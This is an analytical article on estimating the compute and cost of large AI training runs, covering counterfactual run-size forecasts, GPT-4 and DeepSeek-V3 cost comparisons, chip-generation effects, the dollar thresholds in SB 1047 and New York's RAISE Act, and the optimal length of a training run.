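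The engineer allowed about a year for the buyer to receive the chips and learn to run ten times as many together as OpenAI had used for GPT-4, which left roughly a year for the run itself. The engineer then multiplied an estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2×10^25 FLOP, by a factor for each difference: ten times the chips, each three times as fast, running for 2.5 to 3 times as long at half the utilisation, with a further factor of 1.5 because the H100 can use 8-bit numbers. The product is between 56 and 68, which the engineer rounded down to 50 to get 10^27 FLOP, with a 90% range of 3×10^26 to 4×10^27.

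The $10 billion is an acquisition cost, whereas Cotra's $1 billion is a rental cost. On an amortised basis, a year-long run would use up about $3 billion of the $10 billion. That gives 3×10^17 FLOP per dollar, close to the 4×10^17 in Cotra's original forecast.

xAI has since come close to carrying out this plan. In the forecast that accompanies AI 2027, the company spent $7 billion on AI servers in 2024 and got the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. Grok 4 followed in July 2025, at half the post's central estimate and well inside its range. The 246 million chip-hours it used would have kept 200,000 chips busy for only 51 days. xAI could therefore have done a much larger run if it had kept the whole cluster on one model for the year that the engineer assumed.

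### Limits on supply

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, Epoch AI set aside the question of whether anybody would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars needed for the largest runs. Its researchers estimated four physical limits separately, and the tightest one sets the size of the run:

FLOP = min(power limit, chip limit, data limit, latency limit)

For example, Epoch AI estimated the power limit by starting with American data centres, which could draw about 40 gigawatts in 2024. At 15% growth a year, they could draw 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the company with the largest share would have a third of this and could put 80% of its share into one run, which gives a limit of 8 gigawatts.

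The researchers then estimated the power needed for a run of 2×10^29 FLOP. They started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 4×10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But chips should do four times as much work per watt by then, 8-bit numbers should double that, and running three times as long cuts the power needed to a third. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200 times Llama's power, or about 6 gigawatts, which fits within the 8.

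Latency, the last of the four, is the least familiar. In each training step, text has to pass through the model's layers one after another, forwards and then backwards, and adding chips does not shorten that sequence. A lab can put more text into each step, but past a certain point this brings little improvement. The number of steps that fit into a few months therefore limits the size of the run.

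| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across linked US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | — | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2×10^29 FLOP, 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year from July 2025, they would reach that size in the spring of 2029.

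Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027 also starts from supply, but from one company's chips:

FLOP = world stock of chips × lab's share × share used for training × peak speed × utilisation × time

Dean projected the world stock of AI chips by multiplying two annual growth rates, 1.35-fold for chip efficiency and 1.65-fold for production, with advanced packaging and fast memory as the bottlenecks. In this projection, the stock grows from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. For a run from July 2025 to February 2026, Dean forecast that the leading company would have 9% of 18 million H100-equivalents and use 40% of its share for training. That is about 650,000, enough for 4×10^27 FLOP in eight months at 30% utilisation. The next run, ending in March 2027, reaches 2×10^28 FLOP.

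Chip supply grew about as Dean expected. His forecast implies 1.6 million H100-equivalents for the leading company in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million at the end of that year. But nobody has announced a run of 4×10^27 FLOP, and the largest known run is an eighth of that size. Either a lab did such a run without disclosing it, or the labs used their chips for other things. Dean had described the supply estimates as informed but the split between uses as a best guess.

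So "could have trained" has two meanings. Cotra and the engineer started with a fixed amount of money and calculated how many chips it would buy at the market price, which gives an affordable run. Epoch AI's 2030 study and Dean started with a fixed supply and let spending depend on it, which gives a feasible run. For 2030, Cotra's original inputs give 9×10^27 FLOP, and Epoch AI's limits give about twenty times that. Cotra's revised price-performance narrows the gap to a little over twofold, so most of the original gap comes from the assumed price of a FLOP.

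Supply eventually limits how much labs can spend on training. When Epoch AI projected how many models would cross regulatory thresholds, its researchers started with investment and then added up the electricity that all the runs would need. The total for 2030 was unreasonably high in two of their three scenarios, so they lowered their investment projections.

### A run that never happened

Nobody can observe a run that a lab decided against. If an analyst claims that a lab could have done a run of 4×10^27 FLOP last winter, no later event will settle the claim, whereas everyone can see that the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million was wrong. New evidence can still improve the inputs to the analyst's estimate, such as the number of chips the lab had.

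The result can also depend on what the analyst holds fixed. Epoch AI assumed a company could put 80% of its power into one run, while Dean assumed 40% of its chips, a twofold difference. The $10 billion order would have taken between 18% and 36% of the roughly 550,000 H100s that Nvidia expected to ship in 2023. An order of that size would probably have raised the price or left other buyers without chips, but the calculation ignores both effects.

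*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that when an estimate multiplies five guesses, each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of 4.6. That error is tolerable, but only if there are some grounds for every guess, since a single baseless one makes the whole estimate unreliable. A commenter there describes refusing to publish a forecast of the market for carbon fibre in cars because reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart.

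This argument is much stronger against Cotra's estimate of how much computation transformative AI requires than against her estimate of the affordable run. Companies' cash, market values and chip prices are public, although the share of its borrowing power that a company would risk on one run is not. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra spent relatively little time on the spending and price forecasts, so it is a little surprising that they held up as well as they did.

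Defenders of the counterfactual reply that an analyst can state the assumptions and let others change them. Hadshar did this with Cotra's model, replacing her inputs with the superforecasters'. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years instead of every 2.5, and the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5. With these inputs, the chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. Hadshar also identified growth in spending as the input that mattered most, so anyone who disputes the result can examine that assumption first.

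Epoch AI's projection of model counts has three investment scenarios for 2030. In the conservative scenario, progress disappoints and the largest cluster costs $30 billion. In the median scenario, the historical trend continues and it costs $200 billion. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect widespread automation and pay for a $1 trillion cluster. The scenarios also vary two other inputs, and they give 61, 235 and 528 models above 10^26 FLOP. A regulator can see from this that dozens of models would exceed 10^26 FLOP even if progress disappointed. A wide range can be enough for other decisions too, since even the lowest figure in Epoch AI's power estimates, 10^28 FLOP, is a thousand times the EU's threshold.

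Cotra stated her assumptions but gave single numbers instead of ranges for spending and prices. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who thought this made the model overconfident.

### What a complete counterfactual must specify

An analyst who says that a lab could have trained a model of a certain size should give five things.

- The date, which fixes prices and the best chip on sale. The analyst should also say whether the lab may wait for a newer one.
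- The budget, and its cost basis (acquisition, rental or amortised).
- The chips the lab could have obtained by that date, allowing for delivery.
- The duration. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training runs since 2018 to longer training, and the engineer's range of 6 to 15 months is a factor of 2.5 by itself.
- What the lab gives up. The commenter on *Takeoff speeds update* sets GPT-4.5's $400 million beside the $7 billion that OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. If a run normally takes about 5% of a lab's budget, being able to pay for the run does not mean being able to pay for everything that goes with it.

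None of the four estimates has all five:

| | Cotra | $10 billion post | Epoch AI, 2030 limits | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Any year from 2025 | Purchase in 2023, run done in two years | 2030 | Five periods to December 2027 |
| Budget | $1 billion in 2025, then growing | $10 billion of hardware | Open | Follows from the chips |
| Chips | As many as the money buys | 100,000–200,000 H100s after a wait | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | A share of the world stock |
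| Duration | Open | 6–15 months | 2–9 months | 5–12 months |
| Given up | Not stated | Not stated | Up to 80% of the company's AI capacity | Nothing beyond its usual training share |

For example, in January 2026 OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and roughly half of its computing served customers. If it had put the other half into one run for 90 days at 35% utilisation, it could have done about 2.3×10^27 FLOP, nearly five times Grok 4. The chip time would have cost about $3.2 billion at the H100 contract price of October 2025, and OpenAI would have had to stop all its other research and training for three months. A reader who doubts that OpenAI could have linked chips at several sites can change the number of chips and keep the other assumptions.

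## How a newer chip changes the cost of the same run

A finished training run has a fixed size in FLOP, but the cost of that much computation depends on the chip. A lab that repeated an old run on this year's accelerators would need fewer chip-hours and pay a different price for each, and its bill might be a third of the original. A cost figure therefore needs a date as well as a cost basis. That date could be the day the manufacturer announced the chip, the day the lab received it, the day the run began, or the day whose prices the analyst uses.

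A lab can train a model years after getting the chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, after training it that November and December, according to *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. The United States banned their sale to China in October 2023, so DeepSeek had probably had its chips for a year or more. It estimated the cost of the run at $5.6 million, using a price of $2 per chip-hour. The same chip-hours would cost $4.7 million at the one-year H100 contract price of October 2025 ($1.70) and $6.6 million at that of March 2026 ($2.35).

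A chip's speed is known when it is announced, but labs can't train on it until later. The engineer who costed the $10 billion hardware order allowed a year for delivery and setup. For a lab that owns its chips, the delivery date determines what it paid and which runs it could do. An estimate of what a lab actually spent on a rental basis should use prices from the start of the run. Prices on the date of the analysis are the right ones for estimating what a rival would have to pay to do the same run now, but people often quote that figure as what the first lab spent.

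### GPT-4 on two chips

In the SemiAnalysis article *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) estimated that OpenAI used 2.15×10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, on about 25,000 A100s over 90 to 100 days. At $1 per A100-hour, they put the cost at about $63 million. They estimated that with the newer chips of July 2023, about 8,192 H100s could do the same computation in 55 days for $21.5 million, at $2 per H100-hour.

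An H100 is 3.2 times as fast as an A100 in 16-bit arithmetic and, in this comparison, costs twice as much per hour. The chips alone therefore account for a 1.6-fold saving, not a threefold one.

Most of the rest comes from utilisation. At top speed, 25,000 A100s would do about 6.4×10^25 FLOP in 95 days, so GPT-4's training used 34% of what the chips could do. That agrees with the 32% to 36% in the article. At top speed, 8,192 H100s would do about 3.85×10^25 FLOP in 55 days, so the re-priced run would have to use 56% of what the chips could do. Patel and Wong gave only the number of chips, the days and the price for the H100 case, so readers have to calculate the utilisation to notice the change. At 34% utilisation, the H100s would need 90 days instead of 55, and the run would cost $36 million.

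A small discrepancy accounts for the remaining difference. At $1 per chip-hour, $63 million pays for 63 million chip-hours, but 25,000 chips running for 100 days supply only 60 million. Running them for 95 days would cost $57 million.

| Run | Utilisation | Chip-hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 A100s for 95 days | 34% | 57 million | $1 | $57 million |
| H100s, as published | 56% | 10.8 million | $2 | $21.5 million |
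| H100s at the A100s' utilisation | 34% | 17.8 million | $2 | $36 million |
| H100s, best 16-bit rate of 2024 | 40% | 15.1 million | $2 | $30 million |
| H100s, best 8-bit rate of 2024 | 35% | 8.6 million | $2 | $17 million |

The last two rows use figures from *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), another SemiAnalysis article. It reported that labs doing trillion-parameter runs on H100s reached at most 40% of the chip's 16-bit speed and 35% of its 8-bit speed.

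So 56% utilisation could not be achieved in 16-bit arithmetic even a year later. The H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so the same 8,192 chips and 55 days imply an ordinary utilisation of 28%. If Patel and Wong assumed an 8-bit run, their $21.5 million estimate was reasonable, and the extra saving came from a feature of the new chip that a lab has to learn to use. Some gain in 16-bit utilisation is also plausible. They blamed GPT-4's low figure partly on frequent failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies, and partly on slow links between what they suspected were several smaller clusters. Both problems should be smaller in a run on a third as many chips.

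The starting point is also uncertain. In 2024 Patel and Nishball put the number of A100s at about 20,000, with the same FLOP count and number of days. That would raise GPT-4's utilisation to about 42% and lower its cost at $1 per A100-hour to about $46 million.

While buyers are still competing for a newer chip, its price can be too high to make a run cheaper. At equal utilisation, an H100 saves money only if it rents for less than 3.2 times the price of an A100. Patel and Wong assumed it would rent for twice as much. The engineer with the $10 billion budget, also writing in 2023, assumed a rental price of $5 an hour. At that price, the H100 run at 34% utilisation would have cost $89 million, well above the A100 figure.

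OpenAI could hardly have used H100s for the run, because it trained GPT-4 in 2022, and Patel and Wong expected nine firms to have more than 8,192 of the chips by the end of 2023. They used the $21.5 million figure to show that many firms would soon have enough computing power to train a model of GPT-4's size. That is a fair use of the figure, but as an estimate of what GPT-4 cost, it would be too low by a factor of two or three.

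### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

The same questions arise when an analyst compares runs by different labs, but those runs also differ in size. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million H800-hours for pre-training, the main phase in which the model learns from text. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000 hours, and post-training took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. DeepSeek says this covers only the official training of V3, not the earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

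The $2 figure is a rental price, which DeepSeek did not pay because it largely owned the hardware. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company mostly runs its own data centres and shares its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that spun it off in 2023.

DeepSeek's chip-hour count for V3 holds up well when checked. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* applies the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have taken 55 days to do this only if its utilisation was rather low. Epoch AI thinks the real puzzle is why the run was so expensive. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for how training computation grows with model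 size and predicts 2.5 million chip-hours, about 10% below DeepSeek's count. Its predicted cost, however, is $2.9 million, roughly half of DeepSeek's, because it assumes a price of little more than $1 per chip-hour.

GPT-4's $63 million is about twelve times the $5.3 million cost of V3's pre-training. The comparison is fair because both figures cover one final run at rental prices. GPT-4 needed 6.5 times as many FLOP, and V3's H800s at $2 an hour do about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per dollar as GPT-4's A100s at $1 an hour. The remaining factor of 1.1 is utilisation. Measured against 16-bit speed, V3's pre-training ran at 35%, compared with 30% for GPT-4, which is inferred from the 63 million chip-hours behind its cost.

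Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) and DeepSeek-V3 were trained on the same generation of chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares Llama's 30.84 million H100-hours with V3's 2.788 million H800-hours, an elevenfold difference between models of similar ability. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so a newer chip explains none of the difference. Meta and DeepSeek also trained on almost the same amount of text. But Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, estimates that Llama needs 2,448 billion FLOP per token, compared with 250 billion for V3.

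| Source of the gap | GPT-4 to V3 | Llama 3.1 405B to V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer FLOP | 6.5 | 10 |
| Newer chip, per dollar | 1.6 | 1 |
| Utilisation | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Computing counted | 1 | 1 |
| Total | about 12 | about 11 |

The FLOP row shows what researchers usually call algorithmic efficiency, though it also includes the effect of better training data. It probably underestimates the gain over GPT-4, because V3 is the better model. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Amodei writes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats the original GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks.

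Some of this efficiency may have come from other companies' computing. Patel and colleagues believe that part of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models, and Amodei took no position on such reports. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers gets some of the benefit of that model's training without paying for it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes the evidence on this as patchy but weakly suggestive of several-fold savings. If V3 benefited in this way, the value in the "computing counted" row should be larger than 1, though nobody outside DeepSeek can say by how much.

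### The argument of early 2025

Software developers noticed V3's cost immediately. Simon Willison, who blogs about language models, wrote that a frontier-class model, at least by 2024's standards, could now be trained for less than $6 million. Investors noticed only after 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, and people began comparing DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions that American companies were spending.

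Amodei replied about a week after R1's release. He mainly argued that the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling, perhaps fourfold a year, as methods and hardware improve. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for "a few $10M's" 9 to 12 months earlier, so by January 2025 a model of the same quality should have cost three to four times less. Amodei judged V3 worse than Sonnet by an amount worth about a factor of two in training cost. Multiplying the two factors gives an expected cost about eight times lower than Sonnet's, so V3 was "on-trend at best".

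Amodei said the fourfold rate was a guess, but other evidence supports it. In Epoch AI's data, algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance improves by 49% a year, for a combined gain of about 4.5-fold. Training cost fell twelvefold from GPT-4 to V3 over two to three years, or 2.3-fold to 3.5-fold a year, and V3 was the stronger model. This evidence suggests that V3 was not far ahead of the trend.

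The factor of two for quality is harder to defend, because it rests on Amodei's judgement and Anthropic's internal tests, while DeepSeek's published benchmarks show the two models about equal. If Sonnet cost $30 million, the trend alone would predict $7.5 million to $10 million for a model like V3, and Amodei's quality discount would lower that to between $3.8 million and $5 million. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is below the first range and above the second. It is within a factor of two of either prediction, a much smaller gap than the idea that DeepSeek had matched billions of dollars of work with $6 million implies. Amodei was not a neutral source, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and the essay argues for tighter export controls, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on his neutrality.

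Patel and colleagues went further and called the $6 million figure wrong, comparing it to presenting one part on a product's bill of materials as the whole cost. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on hardware over its history. They estimated that it had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Most of the rest were H20s, a weaker model made for China. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate.

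Amodei also cited 50,000 chips, worth about $1 billion, but he named SemiAnalysis as his source for the mix of chips, so the two estimates are not independent. The gap between $1 billion and $1.6 billion looks like the mark-up from bare chips to complete servers, which Cottier and colleagues estimate at a factor of 1.64.

A fleet of 50,000 chips provides 438 million chip-hours a year, and V3's training used 0.6% of that. The $6 million and $1.6 billion figures are both believable because the first is a rental charge for two months on 2,048 chips and the second is the purchase price of everything the company could use. DeepSeek had said which costs its figure excluded, but readers mistakenly compared its final run with other companies' whole budgets.

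Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had misreported the run itself. It said V3 needed so little computation because of better methods. Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model without V3's improvements, took about twice the computation and did significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency. Amodei had compared V3 to American models seven to ten months older, so his view and Epoch AI's were closer than the tone of the debate suggested.

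DeepSeek's paper on R1 gave no figure for computing, which Patel and colleagues took as a sign that the figure would have revealed a larger supply of chips. Epoch AI instead tried to estimate it. It took 8,000 training steps from the R1 paper, and 1,024 questions per step and 64 attempts per question from an earlier DeepSeek paper. With an average of 4,000 tokens per attempt, that makes about 2 trillion tokens. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, the total is 6×10^23 FLOP, or about $1 million at V3's utilisation. Half as many questions would halve the cost, and a second round of training could as easily double it. Even so, R1's extra training would have cost less than V3 did. Epoch AI notes that the estimate leaves out experiments and staff.

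By April 2026, Epoch AI estimated R1's total compute at 4×10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative 4×10^25 for OpenAI's o1, which R1 resembled. It added that many claims about how little R1 cost were overstated.

### Chips with the same peak speed

The comparison of V3 with Llama treated the H800 and the H100 as equals, because the cost formula contains only peak speed and utilisation. But the H800 is weaker in a way that peak speed doesn't reflect. According to Zhao and colleagues, Nvidia cut the speed of NVLink, the connection between the eight chips in a server, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

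V3 depends heavily on such connections. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so much of it is divided into separate blocks called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so data for almost every token has to move between chips. Each token's data, 7,168 numbers of two bytes each, goes to eight experts in each of 58 layers. Epoch AI calculated that this comes to about 10^20 bytes over 14.8 trillion tokens. Sending it all over the network between servers, at 50 gigabytes per second per chip, would take more than 11 days. Training involves several such transfers, and together they could easily have taken longer than the entire 55-day run.

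DeepSeek's engineers changed the model to suit the chip. They divided its 256 experts into eight groups, put each group on one server, and allowed a token to visit at most four servers. A token needed by several experts on the same server crosses the slow network once, and NVLink, which is about four times faster even on the H800, carries it the rest of the way. They also had chips compute on one batch of text while sending another, and avoided the common technique of splitting each layer across a server's chips, because the reduced NVLink made it inefficient. These workarounds used some computing capacity too, with up to 20 of each H800's processing units handling data traffic during training.

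It is uncertain how many extra chip-hours the H800's weak connections added, partly because V3's utilisation depends on the peak speed assumed for the chip. Epoch AI got 23% by assuming the H800s were PCIe cards, the slower of two versions, with an 8-bit peak of 1.5×10^15 FLOP per second. Zhao and colleagues later stated that DeepSeek uses the SXM version. With the 8-bit speed that Patel and Nishball give for the H100, about 1.98×10^15, utilisation is 17%, half the best rate they reported for H100s. If DeepSeek had matched that rate, V3's pre-training would have taken 1.3 million chip-hours and cost $2.6 million. The saving is an upper limit on the effect of the weak connections, since mixture-of-experts models are hard to train efficiently on any chip.

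Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 system joins 72 chips by NVLink, compared with eight in an H100 server, so many more chips can read each other's memory at full speed. This helps because dividing a model's layers among groups of chips leaves chips waiting for one another. Patel and Wong reported that OpenAI trained GPT-4 by splitting each layer across eight A100s, because NVLink reached no further, and dividing the layers among 15 groups of chips.

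Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast V3 could produce text if communication were the only limit. Each user would get 67 tokens per second on a system with ordinary network cards and about 1,200 on one with the GB200's connections, a figure they describe as purely theoretical. Both figures are for running a finished model and can't be applied directly to training, where a chip spends more of its time calculating.

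Patel and Nishball warned in 2024 that the failure of one chip or one optical link in the large system could take down all 72 chips, whereas the same fault in an H100 server stops eight. In a later SemiAnalysis article, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) reported tests on more than 2,000 H100s and made the GB200's unreliability one of their themes. They concluded that the comparison between the two generations is not as simple as Nvidia suggests.

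An analyst who estimates the cost of an H100 run on GB200s from the ratio of the chips' peak speeds can't tell in advance whether the estimate is too high or too low. Counts in H100-equivalents have the same problem, because they leave out both the better connections and the extra downtime of newer chips.

### Cost thresholds in law

Lawmakers who put a dollar threshold in a statute have to say which prices count. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers of very large models. An early version would have covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or any model expected to be as capable as one trained with that much in 2024. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a commentary on the amendments, describes how they dropped the capability test and added a requirement that the computing cost more than $100 million.

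The final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* calculated training cost using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". For models made by further training an existing one, the bill used a lower threshold of $10 million and the price at the start of that further training, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Because the price was set at the start, a developer could know before the run whether the law applied, and a later fall in chip prices could not exempt a model.

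The bill did not specify which chip to price. At SemiAnalysis's July 2023 prices and 34% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $260 million on A100s and $165 million on H100s. On the H100 assumptions that Patel and Wong published, it would cost exactly $100 million, and the law would not apply because the cost had to exceed that amount. A developer would presumably have used the chips and hours of its own run, but a regulator checking the claim from outside would have had to choose which chips and hours to assume.

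Cheaper chips would also have meant that the rule covered fewer models. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP costs $160 million. If price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, that cost would fall below $100 million in about 14 months, and from then on only models trained with well over 10^26 FLOP would have met both the compute and cost conditions. According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, a state agency could have changed the FLOP threshold from 2027 but not the dollar threshold, which was indexed to inflation.

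New York's legislature passed a similar test in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. The act defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run at the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training began. To count as a frontier model, a model had to use more than 10^26 FLOP in training and have a compute cost above $100 million. Published prices don't reflect the negotiated contracts under which most large users rent.

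The act also covered models trained on the outputs of a frontier model, if the training cost more than $5 million. A run that used as many GPU-hours as V3's would cost more than that at $2 per GPU-hour and less at $1.70.

The governor signed a revised RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's amended text defines a frontier model by 10^26 FLOP alone, counting later training as well as the original run. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that a revenue test has replaced the compute test for the large developers with the heaviest duties. The revision follows California's SB 53 (the successor to SB 1047), which sets the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

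Lawmakers now use revenue instead of training cost to separate small companies from large ones. Inside Global Tech describes SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold as a way to leave out small companies, and a California State Assembly analysis gives the same reason for adding a revenue threshold to SB 53. A company's accounts show its revenue, whereas estimating the cost of a run requires choosing a chip and a rental price. When New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a run of 10^26 FLOP will count whatever the chip or price. As chips get cheaper and more companies can pay for such a run, the revenue test will determine which of them face the full set of duties.

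## Whether to start now or wait for newer chips

A lab might do better to wait if next year's chips will do the same run for less money, but it can't train while it waits. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) turned this trade-off into a short calculation in *The longest training run*. Epoch AI's view that a run should last no more than about nine months comes from a later version of that calculation.

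### The best time to start

Suppose a lab has a fixed budget and must finish by a deadline T. At some date S it spends the whole budget on chips, and it trains on them until T. Price-performance grows at a steady rate g, so the chip speed that the budget buys is proportional to e^(gS). The size of the run is that speed times the length of the run:

computation ∝ e^(gS) × (T − S)

A later start makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. To find the best start, we differentiate with respect to S and set the result to zero:

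e^(gS) × [g × (T − S) − 1] = 0

The exponential is never zero, so the term in brackets must be zero, which gives T − S = 1/g. The best run length therefore depends only on g, the rate at which chips improve, and not on the budget or the deadline.

Sevilla and colleagues used g = 0.281, which means that a dollar buys 32% more speed each year, and calculated a break-even run length of 3.55 years. At that rate, waiting a month gives the lab chips that are 2.3% faster, but a month is also 2.3% of 3.55 years, so the gain and the loss cancel. In a shorter run, a month is a larger share of the time, so waiting loses more time than the faster chips save.

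Faster progress shortens the best run length. Epoch AI's more recent figure of 49% a year makes g about 0.40 and the best length 2.5 years. The best length also depends on the number format used to measure chip speed. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), which fits trends to Epoch AI's data on chips, finds that the price of a unit of 16-bit speed falls 30% a year, which gives 2.8 years. If each chip is priced at the lowest precision it supports, the price falls 41% a year and the best length is 1.9 years.

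The table shows how much computation a lab with a deadline five years away would get from each starting date. One unit is a year of computation on the chips the lab could buy today with its budget.

| Start | Length of run | Chips improve 32% a year | Chips improve 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 years | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| In 1 year | 4 years | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| In 2 years | 3 years | 5.3 | 6.7 |
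| In 3 years | 2 years | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| In 4 years | 1 year | 3.1 | 4.9 |

At the slower rate, the best start date is about a year and a half away, but a lab that started today would get only 6% less. Starting a year or so before or after the best date makes little difference.

In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out when to buy a computer to finish a calculation of fixed size as soon as possible. Assuming that computing speed per dollar doubles every 18 months, they found that it is best to start at once unless the job would take more than 26 months, which is again 1/g. Someone with a 41-month job would finish about three months sooner by waiting a year first. If speed per dollar grows 49% a year, the threshold is 30 months, and no known training run has taken anywhere near that long. So a lab that wants a particular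 model as soon as possible gains nothing by waiting for better chips.

### Where the nine months come from

The 3.55-year result rests on several simplifications. The lab's budget doesn't grow, its training methods don't improve, it keeps the same chips throughout, and it gains nothing by finishing before the deadline. Chips also get better smoothly, and the run pays the full purchase price of its hardware. Sevilla and colleagues relaxed some of these. Whatever else grows while the lab waits adds to g:

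| What improves while the lab waits | Combined rate | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budget | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

A growing budget is no longer a reason to wait if the lab can spend new money on new chips during the run. The best run length then goes back to 3.6 years, or 10.2 months if methods are also improving. With a fixed budget, being able to change chips makes no difference, because the lab does best by spending all the money on a single date.

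The rate of improvement for methods came from image-recognition models, and Sevilla and colleagues thought it was probably too low. In 2025 Epoch AI recalculated the limit, assuming that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold. It left out budgets, reasoning that labs can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips to a run under way. The new limit was 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

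Methods account for 1.10 of the combined improvement rate of 1.40, and chips for 0.30. Raising the improvement in chips from 35% to 49% a year shortens the limit by about two weeks, to 8.0 months. If only chips improved, the limit would be more than three years. The nine-month limit therefore depends mostly on progress in methods, and a lab that commits to a long run risks training with outdated ones.

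### How labs really choose

In 2023 students mentored by Epoch AI tested the calculation on 95 past training runs. The longest had lasted six months, which exceeded only the shortest version of the limit, then 5.4 months. But developers did not seem to time their runs to catch better chips. The average run used a chip released two and a half years earlier, with about half the speed per dollar of the best one on sale. The trade-off also implies that runs on less efficient chips should be longer, but the students found that pattern in only one year, for which they had four runs. They were more than 95% confident that the calculation did not describe how developers chose the length of their runs, though they still found the limits plausible.

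This evidence is weaker for frontier labs. The students checked the larger runs separately, but they counted any run above 10^20 FLOP as large, and that is a millionth of a 10^26 run. A developer that trains on old chips it already owns also isn't necessarily wasting money. Under the depreciation rule that Cottier and colleagues use, an old chip loses value as fast as new ones improve, so an hour on a slower chip costs proportionally less.

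The calculation's weakest assumption is that the whole purchase price of the chips should be charged to one run, as on the acquisition basis, although the chips still have nearly all of their useful life left after 90 days. On a rental basis, 10 million chip-hours cost the same whether the lab uses 1,000 chips for 10,000 hours or 10,000 chips for 1,000 hours. Shortening the run then doesn't raise its cost, so the best plan is to wait until the last moment and rent an enormous cluster. Sevilla and colleagues accept this for runs that need only a small fraction of the chips on the market. But nobody could rent enough chips at short notice for the largest runs, and a run can be spread over only a limited number of chips at once.

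Chips also improve in jumps. Nvidia releases a new generation every one to two years, so a lab that puts off a three-month run by a few weeks will usually buy the same chip at about the same price.

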